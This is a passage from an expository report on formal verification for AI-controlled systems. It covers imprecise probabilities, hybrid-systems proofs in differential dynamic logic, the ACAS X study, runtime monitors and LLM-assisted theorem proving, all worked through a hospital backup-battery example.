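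Working backwards from 2 kWh still gives the worst case for the battery, except that nature now picks r = 0.4 at each step. The probability of emptying is 1 with 2 kWh left, 0.6 with 4 kWh, 0.36 with 6 kWh, 0.216 with 8 kWh and 0.1296 with 10 kWh. (These five numbers also serve as a certificate, since a simple program can check each one against the one before it.)

If a state has more than two successors, nature first gives each its minimum probability. It then gives what remains to the worst successor until it reaches its maximum, then to the next worst, and so on. Suppose the supply stays off with probability 0.3 to 0.5, returns at half power with probability 0.1 to 0.3, and returns fully with probability 0.3 to 0.5. The minimums add up to 0.7. Of the remaining 0.3, nature adds 0.2 to "stays off" and 0.1 to "half power", so the worst-case probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Calculating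 this takes little more work than a step with known probabilities.

So far it hasn't mattered whether r is the same in every hour, but it does matter for the probability that a cut lasts exactly two hours. If r is unknown but fixed, this probability is (1 − r)r, which is 0.24 when r is 0.4 or 0.6 and 0.25 when r is 0.5. If r can change from hour to hour, it is (1 − r₁)r₂, which ranges from 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The statement "r is between 0.4 and 0.6" fits both cases, so a modelling language has to specify which case applies.

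*Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (2018) defines two readings of an interval Markov chain. The transition probabilities are chosen from their intervals either once, at the start, or again at every step. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (Bart, Delahaye and colleagues, 2017) proves that both readings give the same highest and lowest probabilities of ever reaching a given state.

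The two-hour example is consistent with this. A cut of exactly two hours is one that reaches "6 kWh and on", and an interval chain gives the range from 0.16 to 0.36 on either reading. Even when nature picks only once, it picks separately for each state. The battery model has a different "off" state for each level of charge, so the r at 10 kWh and the r at 8 kWh are two unknowns. To get 0.24 to 0.25, we need a *parametric* Markov chain, whose transition probabilities are formulas (here r and 1 − r) that can share an unknown.

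Verification is harder when transition probabilities share an unknown parameter. According to *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), checking a standard class of probabilistic properties takes polynomial time for interval decision processes. For parametric chains with a single parameter, deciding whether some value satisfies such a property is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. Suilen and colleagues report harder problems when the number of parameters is unlimited.

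Working backwards depends on nature's choices in different states being independent, a condition known as *rectangularity*. A newer introduction to the subject, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), shows that a class of models must have rectangular uncertainty if it is to allow step-by-step solution for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount rate. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, notes that tying the unknowns together restricts nature, which makes the results less pessimistic but harder to compute.

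The choice also affects which controller is best. If r is fixed, a long run of failures is evidence that r is low, so a controller can benefit from remembering past failures. If nature chooses r independently in each state, past outcomes provide no evidence about r.

### Why chance and open choice combine badly

Programs raise the same problem. Suppose the hospital has two spare lines to the grid and exactly one is faulty, but nobody knows which. A controller tosses a fair coin to decide which line to rely on:

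```
line1_faulty := knight
pick_line1 := flip(1/2)
fails := (pick_line1 = line1_faulty)
```

The command `knight`, named after the economist Frank Knight, draws a ball from an urn that contains "true" and "false" balls in an unknown ratio. The coin picks the faulty line with probability 1/2, whichever line that is, so the probability of failure is exactly 1/2 even though the ratio in the urn is unknown.

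The most common semantics for such programs represents a program as a convex set of distributions over its results. The collection of all such sets is the *convex powerset of distributions*. To run a second program after a first, we take any distribution in the first program's set. For each intermediate result, we choose any distribution the second program allows for that result, and we average these choices, weighted by the first distribution's probabilities. A rule for chaining programs this way is called a *monad* if it satisfies a few laws.

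If the first two statements of the program are swapped, the coin comes first, so its outcome is an intermediate result and the rule allows nature a different choice for each outcome. Nature can always break the line the coin picked, or always the other one, and the probability of failure can be anything from 0 to 1. The order of the two statements changes the answer even though neither refers to the other, so the monad is not *commutative*.

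The wide answer would be right if a saboteur watched the coin and then cut a cable, but it is wrong if the cable broke last winter. A team that assembles a large model from parts can't be expected to track which case it has accidentally described.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, start from two requirements for a language in which people can combine parts safely. First, two lines that don't use each other's results can be swapped, and a line whose result is never used can be deleted. Second, `if` must obey the usual laws, including that a line at the start of both branches can move to just before the `if`.

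These sound harmless, but together they force two different programs to be equal. Here is their derivation applied to the spare lines:

1. Start with the program above, which draws x from `knight`, tosses the coin, and fails if the coin picks line 1 and x is true, or picks line 2 and x is false.
2. Swap the first two lines, so that the coin comes first.
3. Move the draw of x into both branches of an `if` on the coin.
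4. In the second branch, rename x to y.
5. Add an unused draw of y to the first branch and an unused draw of x to the second.
6. Move both draws back out of the `if`, and then to the top of the program.

The last program draws x and y separately. It fails if the coin selects line 1 and x is true, or selects line 2 and y is false. Its probability of failure can be anything from 0 to 1, while the first program's is exactly 1/2. Any semantics that meets both requirements must give the two programs the same meaning.

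The problem arises at steps 3 and 4. Once each branch has its own `knight`, the text doesn't show whether the two draws come from the same urn. Renaming a variable is usually harmless, but here it makes a single unknown look like two separate ones.

Liell-Cock and Staton also recount an older argument with an even worse result. Write t + u for a fair coin toss between t and u, and t ⊕ u for an open choice. Suppose that choosing between two identical options is no choice, that the order of the options is irrelevant, and that the two kinds of choice can be swapped. Then

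t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) + (t ⊕ u) = (t ⊕ u) + (u ⊕ t) = (t + u) ⊕ (u + t) = (t + u) ⊕ (t + u) = t + u.

So every open choice would be equivalent to a fair coin flip, which is the kind of unsupported precision that the open choice was meant to avoid. The convex powerset avoids this because it does not allow the swap in the middle.

### Naming each unknown

Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by giving each Knightian choice a name, as in `knight(a1)`. Two draws with the same name always agree. At step 4, we can still rename the variable `x` to `y`, but both draws keep the name `a1`, so the derivation never reaches a program with two unknowns. To get two unknowns, the programmer has to use two different names, such as `a1` and `a2`.

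A program now stands for a function that takes a true or false value for each name and returns an ordinary probability distribution. If A is the set of names and D(X) the set of distributions over results in X, the function has the form 2^A → D(X). With one name, the spare-line program gives a failure probability of 1/2 whether a1 is true or false. With two names it gives this:

| a1 (used if the coin picks line 1) | a2 (used if the coin picks line 2) | Probability of failure |
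|---|---|---|
| line 1 is faulty | line 1 is faulty | 1/2 |
| line 1 is faulty | line 2 is faulty | 1 |
| line 2 is faulty | line 1 is faulty | 0 |
| line 2 is faulty | line 2 is faulty | 1/2 |

In the second row both lines fail when used, and in the third row neither does. The program with two names no longer encodes the fact that exactly one line is faulty.

To recover a credal set, we allow every probability distribution over the rows. Names also need some bookkeeping, because two teams may both use a1 for different things. Each program therefore carries a list of its names, and combining two programs requires the lists to be disjoint, if necessary after renaming. The technical term for a monad with such labels is a *graded monad*. (Liell-Cock and Staton also describe the construction with Markov categories, and Sarkis and Zanasi (2025), in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in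 Probabilistic Reasoning*, draw a variant of it as string diagrams.)

Theorem 5.6 compares this language with the older approach, the convex powerset. Combining two named programs and then converting the result to a convex set gives a set contained in the one we get by converting each program before combining them. The named language therefore never gives wider bounds, and sometimes gives much narrower ones. For the spare lines, it gives exactly 1/2, where the convex powerset may give the whole range from 0 to 1.

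Theorem 6.2 shows that the names are necessary. For example, a program that returns "true" if line 1 is faulty and one that returns "true" if line 2 is faulty both have the credal set [0, 1]. But if they share the name a1 and a larger program also reports which line is faulty, swapping one for the other changes the results. More generally, the theorem shows that the language is *maximal*, meaning that we can't add any further equations between programs without equating different credal sets or breaking the rules for combining parts.

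The 2024 language has no loops and cannot treat functions as values, and its authors left open how to compute the bounds. Their 2026 paper provides a working version called IMP, a Haskell library of about 1,200 lines. Like Dice, IMP compiles a program into a *binary decision diagram*, a compact graph of yes-or-no choices. An ordinary coin flip has a fixed weight in the diagram, while the compiler leaves the weight of a Knightian choice free. If a programmer combines two parts that use the same name, the compiler reports an error.

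IMP finds exact bounds by trying every combination of extreme values for the Knightian choices, which takes 2^k calculations for k choices. Computing exact bounds is intractable in general. A faster method passes intervals through the diagram once. Its bounds always contain the true value but can be loose, because it doesn't require two occurrences of a name to agree. In one example, the true average score is exactly 0, but the fast method gives bounds of −5 and 5. noDice has efficient algorithms but no names, so swapping two lines can change a program's meaning, as Liell-Cock and Staton point out.

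Names don't solve the problem of the battery's fixed r. A program can draw one named choice at the start of the cut, set r to 0.4 or 0.6 accordingly and keep it for every hour. This gives the right bounds for an empty battery, because (1 − r)⁴ has its extremes at the ends of the range, but the wrong bounds for a two-hour cut. The probability of a two-hour cut is 0.24 for both values of r and for every mixture of them, so the model excludes the true probability of 0.25 when r is 0.5. IMP forbids drawing from the same name twice in one run, so unlike a parametric chain, it has no direct way to express repeated flips of one coin with an unknown bias.

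### Hypotheses that leave part of the world out

All these models assume that someone has listed the possible states and events. A system that learns about its surroundings faces a more basic difficulty, because the truth may not be among the hypotheses it considers. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the learner might observe, and the usual guarantees that it will learn assume that one of these hypotheses is true. But no learner can hold a complete model of a hospital's real surroundings, which include the weather, the grid operators and the computer on which the learner runs. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls such an environment *non-realizable*.

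*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, 2020) describes infra-Bayesianism, in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single complete one. For example, a hypothesis might be that the supply returns each hour with probability at least 0.4, whatever the staff do. Its set contains every distribution that satisfies this condition, including those in which the staff behave in ways nobody could have modelled, so the hypothesis can be true without describing the staff.

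The learner judges a policy by its worst case under each hypothesis, but it still gives the hypotheses prior probabilities. Suppose it gives probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that r is between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that r is between 0.1 and 0.9. The worst-case probabilities of an empty battery are 0.1296 and 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, so the policy's overall score is 0.9 × 0.1296 + 0.1 × 0.6561, or about 0.18. As evidence against the second hypothesis accumulates, the score approaches 0.13. It can't go lower unless the learner also has a narrower hypothesis.

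Each member of Kosoy and Appel's sets combines a probability distribution with a numerical offset. If a worst-case planner only applies Bayes' rule to every member after an observation, it may abandon a plan that it had correctly judged best beforehand. The offset records what the plan would have achieved in the histories that did not happen, which keeps later decisions consistent with the original plan. These sets are called *infradistributions*, and they generalise credal sets much as credal sets generalise single distributions.

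*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a later paper that ARIA helped fund, uses this freedom to leave things out. It includes hypotheses that recommend one action in each state, make predictions only for that action, and allow any outcome for every other action. An engineer could then state what happens if the controller leaves the ambulance unplugged without modeling what happens if the controller plugs it in.

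Infra-Bayesianism provides a semantics, but not yet a notation that a hospital's engineers could use. Liell-Cock and Staton list it among the applications of imprecise probability, and they discussed the subject with Kosoy and Appel at ARIA's workshops in 2023 and 2024. But Liell-Cock and Staton's language has no loops, so it can't express a hypothesis about a controller that runs indefinitely.

### Where the set comes from, and what caution costs

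The bounds 0.4 and 0.6 are as exact as 0.5 and also need justifying, but data can help. If the hospital has records of 100 hours of power cuts, and the supply returned at the end of 50 of those hours, the usual 95% confidence interval for r is about 0.4 to 0.6. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives guarantees for models whose intervals come from samples in this way. The proof then has a second source of doubt, because the data may be misleading and the true r may lie outside the interval.

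Records of rare events are slow to collect. With two cuts a year, each lasting two hours on average, 100 hours of records take 25 years to collect. To show that r is above 0.438, the hospital would need about 250 hours, or more than 60 years. It could use records from other hospitals, but would then have to argue that their supply is equally reliable. Old records may also be a poor guide if the grid has changed since. For these reasons, the set will often rest partly on engineers' judgement. Its advantage over a single number is that engineers can make it wide enough to believe.

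Setting the lower bound of r to zero as a precaution changes the problem. If r is at least 0.01 in every hour, the supply will eventually return with probability 1, but if r may be zero, the supply may never return. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* shows that long-run properties like this one are distinctly harder to verify when intervals include zero.

A set of probabilities wide enough to be credible may be too wide to be useful. If we know nothing about r, we can prove only that the probability of an empty battery lies between 0 and 1, which is worthless. But an unknown in the model doesn't always widen the result. In the Monty Hall game, an example from Liell-Cock and Staton, a contestant picks one of three doors and the host then opens another to reveal a goat. We may not know which door the host prefers when he has two to choose from, yet switching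 still wins with probability exactly 2/3. Unnecessary width often comes from treating one unknown as several. Names or shared parameters can remove it, but they require more computation. If the bounds are still too wide after that, the hospital needs better evidence or a different design, because the language can't supply the missing knowledge.

The remaining objection is that planning for the worst case makes people too cautious. A 12 kWh battery lasts six hours, so it empties only after five failures in a row. Even with r = 0.4, the probability of this is 0.6⁵, or about 0.078, so the hospital meets its specification for every r in the range. Planning for the worst case therefore requires 2 kWh of extra storage, which seems reasonable. Such caution would be much harder to justify if it led the hospital to cancel operations.

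Credal sets can also be less cautious than fully open choices. Staff may plug in the ambulance by hand, and the earlier options were to allow this in every cut or to justify an exact figure of one cut in a thousand. A credal set can express the weaker claim that they do it in *at most* one cut in a hundred. With the larger battery and r = 0.4, the worst case is 0.1296 if the staff's choice is left completely open, and the hospital fails. With the one-in-a-hundred bound, the upper probability stays within the limit. It is about 0.078 if plugging in is independent of the length of the cut, and about 0.088 if the staff do it in exactly the cuts where it does the most harm.

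## Differential equations and hybrid systems

The models so far move in steps, as if the battery lost 2 kWh all at once at the end of each hour. An *ordinary differential equation* describes continuous change instead, by giving the rate at which a quantity changes. If c is the charge in kWh and t is the number of hours since the power cut began, then

c′ = −2 and t′ = 1,

where the prime stands for the rate of change per hour. With c = 10 and t = 0 at the start, these equations determine everything that follows. The rate can also depend on the present state, for example if a fuller battery leaks faster. Physicists and engineers already write many of their models this way, and Dalrymple included several kinds of differential equation in his 2024 list of what ARIA's shared language should be able to represent.

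Differential equations alone don't describe switches, such as the rate's jump from −2 to −4 when the controller plugs in the ambulance. A *hybrid system* changes continuously according to differential equations and also switches between modes.

### Hybrid automata

One common notation for such systems is the *hybrid automaton*, a diagram of modes joined by arrows. Each mode has a *flow*, the differential equation that applies in that mode. Many modes also have a *domain*, a condition that must stay true while the system is in that mode. Each arrow has a *guard*, a condition that must be true before the system can switch modes, and may have a *reset*, which gives some variables new values.

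| Part | For the battery during a power cut |
|---|---|
| Modes | "wards only" and "wards and ambulance" |
| Flows | c′ = −2 for the wards only, c′ = −4 with the ambulance, and t′ = 1 in both modes |
| Domain | c ≥ 0 |
| Guard | the controller may plug in the ambulance only if c ≥ 6 |
| Reset | c := 10 and t := 0 when a cut begins |

A guard permits a switch but doesn't force it, so the automaton leaves the controller's choice open and gives it no probability.

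### Hybrid programs and a first proof

André Platzer's *hybrid programs* describe the same systems as text, which suits proof better because each proof rule can deal with one kind of statement. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, introduce the notation with a water tank. It has seven kinds of statement:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | sets x to the value of e |
| x := * | sets x to any real number |
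| ?F | continues if F is true and abandons the run if not |
| α; β | runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α* | repeats α any finite number of times |
| {x′ = e & F} | follows the equation for any length of time, as long as F stays true |

*Differential dynamic logic*, or dL, is a language for claims about these programs. The formula [α]P means that P is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one. A differential equation may stop at any moment, so when α is a differential equation, [α]P means that P is true at every moment as the system evolves.

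A program may also have no runs, as *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) mentions. Auditors need to watch for this because [α]P is then true whatever P is. If an engineer mistyped a test as ?(c ≥ 12), the 10 kWh battery could never satisfy it, and anyone could prove that the hospital never runs out of power.

The claim that the battery still holds at least 2 kWh at any time in the first four hours of a cut is

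c = 10 ∧ t = 0 → [{c′ = −2, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 4}] c ≥ 2.

The proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true. Here it is c = 10 − 2t.

1. At the start, c is 10 and 10 − 2t is also 10, so the invariant is true.
2. The left side changes at the rate c′ = −2 and the right side at the rate −2t′ = −2. Two quantities that start equal and change at the same rate remain equal.
3. The domain gives t ≤ 4, so c = 10 − 2t is at least 10 − 8 = 2.

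The claim c ≥ 2 could not serve as its own invariant. The charge is falling, so knowing only that it is at least 2 kWh now doesn't show that it will still be at least 2 kWh a minute later.

Under the hourly model, a cut lasts longer than four hours with probability 0.0625. This probability and the proof together imply that the hospital stays within its limit.

### Why an invariant can replace the solution

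In this example we could have solved the equation instead, but solutions are often complicated and sometimes have no formula. Suppose the battery also leaks 1% of its charge per hour, so that c′ = −2 − 0.01c. The solution is c = 210e^(−0.01t) − 200. A proof using this solution would have to reason about exponentials, but *quantifier elimination*, the standard algorithm for the last step, handles only polynomials.

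We can use an invariant to bound the charge without solving the equation, whose solution contains an exponential. The charge only falls, so it never exceeds 10 kWh and the leak never exceeds 0.1 kWh per hour. The quantity c + 2.1t therefore never decreases. It starts at 10, so c ≥ 10 − 2.1t, which is 1.6 kWh after four hours. The exact figure is about 1.77 kWh, so we lose little precision by using the bound. *Representation of a vehicular traffic model using hybrid systems* (2021) explains that this works in general because differential equations are usually simpler than their solutions.

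The hard part is finding the invariant, which no algorithm can do in every case. But Platzer showed that the rules of dL are complete relative to differential equations, so they can prove every true formula if we can settle the questions that involve only differential equations.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X implements the logic. Its core represents an unfinished proof as a conclusion with a list of open goals, according to *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X* (2021). Users and search programs can propose any step, but the core accepts only valid ones. This precaution is worthwhile because, as *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* reports, earlier versions of many of the techniques it uses turned out to be unsound.

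### Leaving the controller some freedom

A model for an AI system should say which actions are safe without fixing the action in advance. The following program lets the controller choose at least every quarter of an hour whether to charge the ambulance:

```
( ( draw := 2  ∪  ( ?(c ≥ 8.5 − 2t); draw := 4 ) );
  s := 0;
  {c′ = −draw, t′ = 1, s′ = 1 & t ≤ 3 and s ≤ 1/4}
)*
```

The clock s measures the time since the last decision. We can prove that the battery holds at least 2 kWh throughout the first three hours, using the invariant c + 2t ≥ 8. The value of c + 2t doesn't change while the ambulance is unplugged. When the ambulance is plugged in, c + 2t falls by 2 per hour, so by at most 0.5 before the next decision, and the test ensures that c + 2t was at least 8.5 beforehand. Since t is at most 3, the invariant gives c ≥ 2.

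A set of permitted actions like this is a *control envelope*. This one allows an hour of ambulance charging in total, because c + 2t starts at 10. The proof covers every controller that stays inside the envelope, but it does not show that the hospital meets its specification. A cut lasts longer than three hours with probability 0.125, which is above the limit.

### The ACAS X study

The most substantial test of this approach concerns ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to prevent mid-air collisions. It advises pilots to climb, descend, or avoid climbing or descending. Its designers computed the advice from a Markov decision process and stored it as a huge table of scores. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) wrote a separate hybrid program, worked out where each piece of advice is safe, and compared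 the results with the table instead of trying to verify the table directly.

The program models two aircraft, one of which carries ACAS X. They are in danger if they come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Both fly straight when seen from above, and the other aircraft, the "intruder", keeps a constant vertical speed. In each pass through the loop, ACAS X either keeps its current advice or issues new advice that passes a safety test. The pilot then chooses any vertical acceleration that complies, usually at least a quarter of gravity, until the aircraft reaches the advised speed.

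The safety test is based on the least a compliant pilot might do. If the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the slowest permitted path is a parabola followed by a straight line. The aircraft is always on or above that path, so the advice is safe if the intruder always stays far enough below the path or to the side of it. Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that if every piece of advice passes this test, the aircraft never come too close, however long the encounter lasts and however often the advice changes. They extended the result to pilots who react late and to advice that the system can correct later.

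The test is a statement about all future times, which is convenient for proof but not for checking a table. Quantifier elimination would have taken too long, so the researchers derived a set of inequalities by hand and proved it equivalent to the test. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the KeYmaera X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method that produces such inequalities automatically.

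The earlier paper *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) reports a comparison with all 648,591,384,375 grid points of the table. A grid point counted as a counterexample if its advice failed the test and some other advice would have passed. For a pilot who reacts after three seconds, about 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples. The 2016 paper limits this check to the roughly 196 billion points with no earlier advice in force and reports similar numbers of counterexamples, which make up nearly 8% of those points.

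In one counterexample, the aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the intruder is 1,200 feet above it and descending at the same rate. If both kept going, they would pass each other's height well before meeting horizontally. The table's advice is not to climb. If the pilot levels off and receives no further advice, the aircraft come within 67 feet of each other vertically about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the designers began improving.

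Many of the other counterexamples were harmless, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. When Jeannin and colleagues counted only points where no later advice was sure to prevent a near collision, between 32 million and 899 million remained, depending on their assumptions about the pilot. That comparison took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores.

The study did not prove that ACAS X is safe. The comparison did not cover the interpolation between grid points that the system performs in flight, and it assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. The proved regions are also conservative, so advice that fails the test isn't necessarily dangerous. But a proof about a fairly simple model exposed faults in a system far too large to verify directly, and the same regions can check later versions of the table. *Formally Verified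 Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later relaxed one assumption by letting the two pilots make independent decisions.

### ModelPlex: checking the model while the system runs

A proof in dL applies to the real hospital only while the hospital behaves like the model. Mitsch and Platzer's method, ModelPlex, turns a proved hybrid program into checks that run alongside the real system. If a check fails, a backup controller takes over and performs an action the proof covers, such as unplugging the ambulance.

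It would be simpler to check the safety condition itself, but by the time the charge is below 2 kWh it is too late. Checking the invariant c + 2t ≥ 8 has the same problem. Once it fails, even unplugging the ambulance can't restore it. ModelPlex therefore looks for behaviour that the model does not allow, using three monitors:

- The *controller monitor* checks each decision before it takes effect. For the battery, it allows a draw of 4 only if c ≥ 8.5 − 2t.
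- The *model monitor* compares successive measurements. If the wards draw 2 kW for a quarter of an hour, the charge should fall by 0.5 kWh. A fall of 0.75 kWh would mean that a cell is failing or that someone has plugged in another device.
- The *prediction monitor* checks whether a decision would still be safe if the battery deviated from the model by up to a stated amount before the next check.

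ModelPlex derives a monitor from a ⟨α⟩ formula that is true exactly if at least one run of the program leads from the earlier measurements to the later ones. Evaluating this formula during a power cut would be far too slow, so the theorem prover simplifies it in advance to plain arithmetic on the measured values. It also proves that whenever the arithmetic check passes, the original formula is true.

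Monitors partly reduce the risk posed by an incorrect world model. The earlier calculation, with an error probability of ε per step, assumed that anything could happen after the first error. With a monitor, the system can often detect the error and respond safely. Mitsch and Platzer stress that this works only if reality can't deviate arbitrarily far from the model between checks. Monitors also miss anything the model leaves out, so they wouldn't detect a fire in the battery room until it affected the charge.

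### Neural networks as controllers

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives a way to verify a neural network controller without writing the network out as a hybrid program and reasoning about it by hand, which few people would try. The method takes a control envelope already proved safe in dL and uses ModelPlex to derive its controller monitor. A separate tool then checks that the network satisfies the monitor for every input consistent with the invariant. In the battery example, the tool would have to show that the network never charges the ambulance when c < 8.5 − 2t. If the check succeeds, the safety proof also covers the network, for unlimited time.

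Teuber and colleagues applied this to neural networks proposed for ACAS X, using the safe regions from Jeannin and colleagues. They checked eight networks, one for each previous piece of advice, against intruders in level flight. Two were safe, but the tool found thousands of regions of unsafe inputs for each of the other six. In one case, the advice changed from climbing to descending, which led to a near collision six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, the two networks that were safe for level flight had counterexamples too.

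These networks, with 270 neurons each, were the largest the method had verified, but Dalrymple wanted ARIA's language to handle networks with 100 million parameters. A large AI system could still propose actions while a small verified network or a ModelPlex monitor decides whether to allow them.

Many other tools calculate, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could have reached. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a neural network that doses a drug, explains that this works only over a limited period because the approximation errors compound from step to step. *Closing the Loop* (2026) therefore verifies a fixed number of steps. It and *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) both model time as discrete, so neither model describes what happens between steps.

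*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts from a conventional controller designed to tolerate errors up to a given size. If the neural network that replaces it stays within that error, the controller's safety guarantee also holds for the network.

Cameras present a further problem, as the taxiing aircraft showed. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a mathematical surrogate, so its results are only as reliable as that surrogate. It divides the possible starting states into cells, searches each cell for failures by simulation, and tries to verify the cells where it finds none.

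### Proofs written by language models

The main drawback of dL is the expert labour it requires, as the hundreds of hours spent on ACAS X show. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, gave this kind of work to GPT-5. The model first paraphrases the problem and then proposes a proof script. KeYmaera X runs the script and reports where it failed. The model then summarises the lessons from that attempt and tries again.

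They tested this on five hard problems, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. KeYmaera X's existing automation solved none of them. GPT-5 solved all five, with a limit of eight runs and $24 per problem, but only two without the summaries. The cooling system had taken a human expert three days. GPT-5 solved it in less than an hour and a half for about $13.

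In another problem, a forest department must keep predator and prey populations above minimum levels. It can add animals at intervals but can't control how long the intervals are. GPT-5 found that the department should bring both populations to the point where births and deaths balance, because they then stay there however long the interval lasts. Its proof is a 49-line script, in which some lines prove that 1 = 1 to get around a bug in KeYmaera X. In a 2025 competition for tools that calculate reachable states, a benchmark with the same equations covered only 3.64 units of time.

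KeYmaera X rejects any invented or mistaken step, so such steps do no harm here. Kabra and colleagues also had GPT-5 design control envelopes, and it succeeded on four of the five problems for at most $10 each. Newer language models may well do better. However, the researchers wrote the hybrid models themselves.

### Adding noise

The wards don't draw exactly 2 kW at every moment. A *stochastic differential equation* adds random noise to the rate:

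dc = −2 dt + 0.5 dW.

Here W is *Brownian motion*, a continuous random path whose change over τ hours is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance τ. After four hours, the charge has mean 2 kWh and standard deviation 1 kWh.

The claim that the charge is at least 2 kWh after four hours is now false in half of all runs. No other lower limit holds in every run either, because normally distributed noise is unbounded. We can only ask for a probability, and the charge reaches zero within four hours with probability about 0.026.

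A proof can then use a quantity whose average never rises instead of an invariant. For this battery, one such quantity is exp(18 − 4.5t − 2c). It starts at e^(−2), about 0.135, and is at least 1 if the charge reaches zero within four hours. The probability of running out of charge in that time is therefore at most 0.135. This bound is valid, but it is five times the true probability and above the hospital's limit. Platzer has defined a stochastic version of dL, but the KeYmaera X proofs described above all use versions without probabilities.

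*Generalised stochastic hybrid systems* combine noise with random switching. Between switches, the state follows a stochastic differential equation. A switch happens when the state reaches a boundary or at a random time, and the new state may also be random. In such a model, the supply could return at any moment instead of only on the hour. Without noise, the battery empties only if the cut lasts five full hours. If the supply still has a 1/2 chance of returning within each hour, the probability of this is 0.5^5, about 0.031, so the hourly model's estimate was too high by a factor of two.

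Engineers who want a dL proof can replace the noise with a bounded disturbance. If the wards draw between 1.8 and 2.2 kW, then c ≥ 10 − 2.2t, and the battery holds at least 1.2 kWh after four hours. This proof is as short as the original, but someone has to justify the bounds.

### Where the mathematics and the machine differ

Some hybrid models switch infinitely often in a finite time, which is called *Zeno behaviour*. Suppose two batteries each supply 2 kW, and a 3 kW generator can charge only one at a time. The controller moves the generator to a battery the instant that battery falls to its reserve. When one battery is at its reserve and the other is 1 kWh above its own, the next switch comes after half an hour, the one after that a quarter of an hour later, then an eighth, and so on, so infinitely many switches happen within one hour.

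A dL loop repeats only finitely often, so no run of this model reaches the end of that hour. We can therefore prove that neither battery falls below its reserve. In reality, the batteries together lose 1 kWh every hour and will soon run down. The proof is valid, but it misses this failure because the model stops just before it. To avoid this, the modeller can let the controller act only at intervals, as a real one does, and let the charge fall below the reserve between actions.

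Variables in dL are exact real numbers, but a computer rounds them. A controller might calculate c + 2t as 8.5 when the true value is slightly less, and then charge the ambulance when the proof forbids it. One remedy is to calculate with intervals certain to contain the true value, and to allow charging only if the whole interval passes the test. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) carry the proof from the hybrid model down to the program that runs on the machine. They use three theorem provers, one of which also checks KeYmaera X itself, and they tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The main remaining assumption is that the physical surroundings match the model, and monitors check this as the system runs.

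*Partial differential equations* describe quantities that vary across space as well as time, such as the temperature inside a battery cell. The cell's state is a whole temperature profile, which takes infinitely many numbers to describe, but a hybrid program has finitely many variables. Engineers usually divide the cell into slices and give each slice an ordinary differential equation. A proof about the slices covers the real cell only if someone also bounds the error from slicing. Otherwise, a hot spot narrower than a slice could start a fire in a battery that the model shows to be cool.

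## Building large models from smaller ones

A safety proof about a hospital needs a world model that covers more than the hospital's battery. The grid determines how long a power cut lasts, the number of patients on ventilators affects how much power the wards draw, and the emergency generator runs only if somebody has ordered fuel. The world model has to join different kinds of description, because power engineers describe grids with differential equations, epidemiologists draw diagrams of people moving between groups, and managers draw office procedures as flowcharts.

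Modellers often combine models by hand, either by exporting data from one and importing it into another or by writing a third model that contains both (Baez, Li and colleagues, *Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams*, 2022). A small change to one part can then require edits throughout the code, according to *An algebraic framework for structured epidemic modelling* (Libkind, Baas and colleagues, 2022). Combining models by hand also makes proofs harder. *Compositional System Dynamics* (Li, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) notes that without a formal rule for joining models, it is unclear how the properties of the whole relate to those of the parts.

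### Categories and string diagrams

Many attempts to supply such a rule use category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies composition. A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C always combine into an arrow from A to C. When we combine three arrows, it doesn't matter which two we combine first, and every object has an identity arrow that changes nothing. For example, the objects can be sets and the arrows functions. In a category of models, the objects can be interfaces, and an arrow from A to B is a system with interface A on one side and B on the other.

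A *string diagram* shows arrows as boxes and objects as wires. Boxes connected in sequence act one after another, and boxes side by side act in parallel. Once we have chosen a category and a meaning for each box, a string diagram has exactly one meaning, whereas the box-and-arrow drawings that Harel and Rumpe discussed had more than a dozen reasonable ones. Moving the boxes without changing their connections doesn't change the diagram's meaning, so redrawing a diagram can be a step in a proof.

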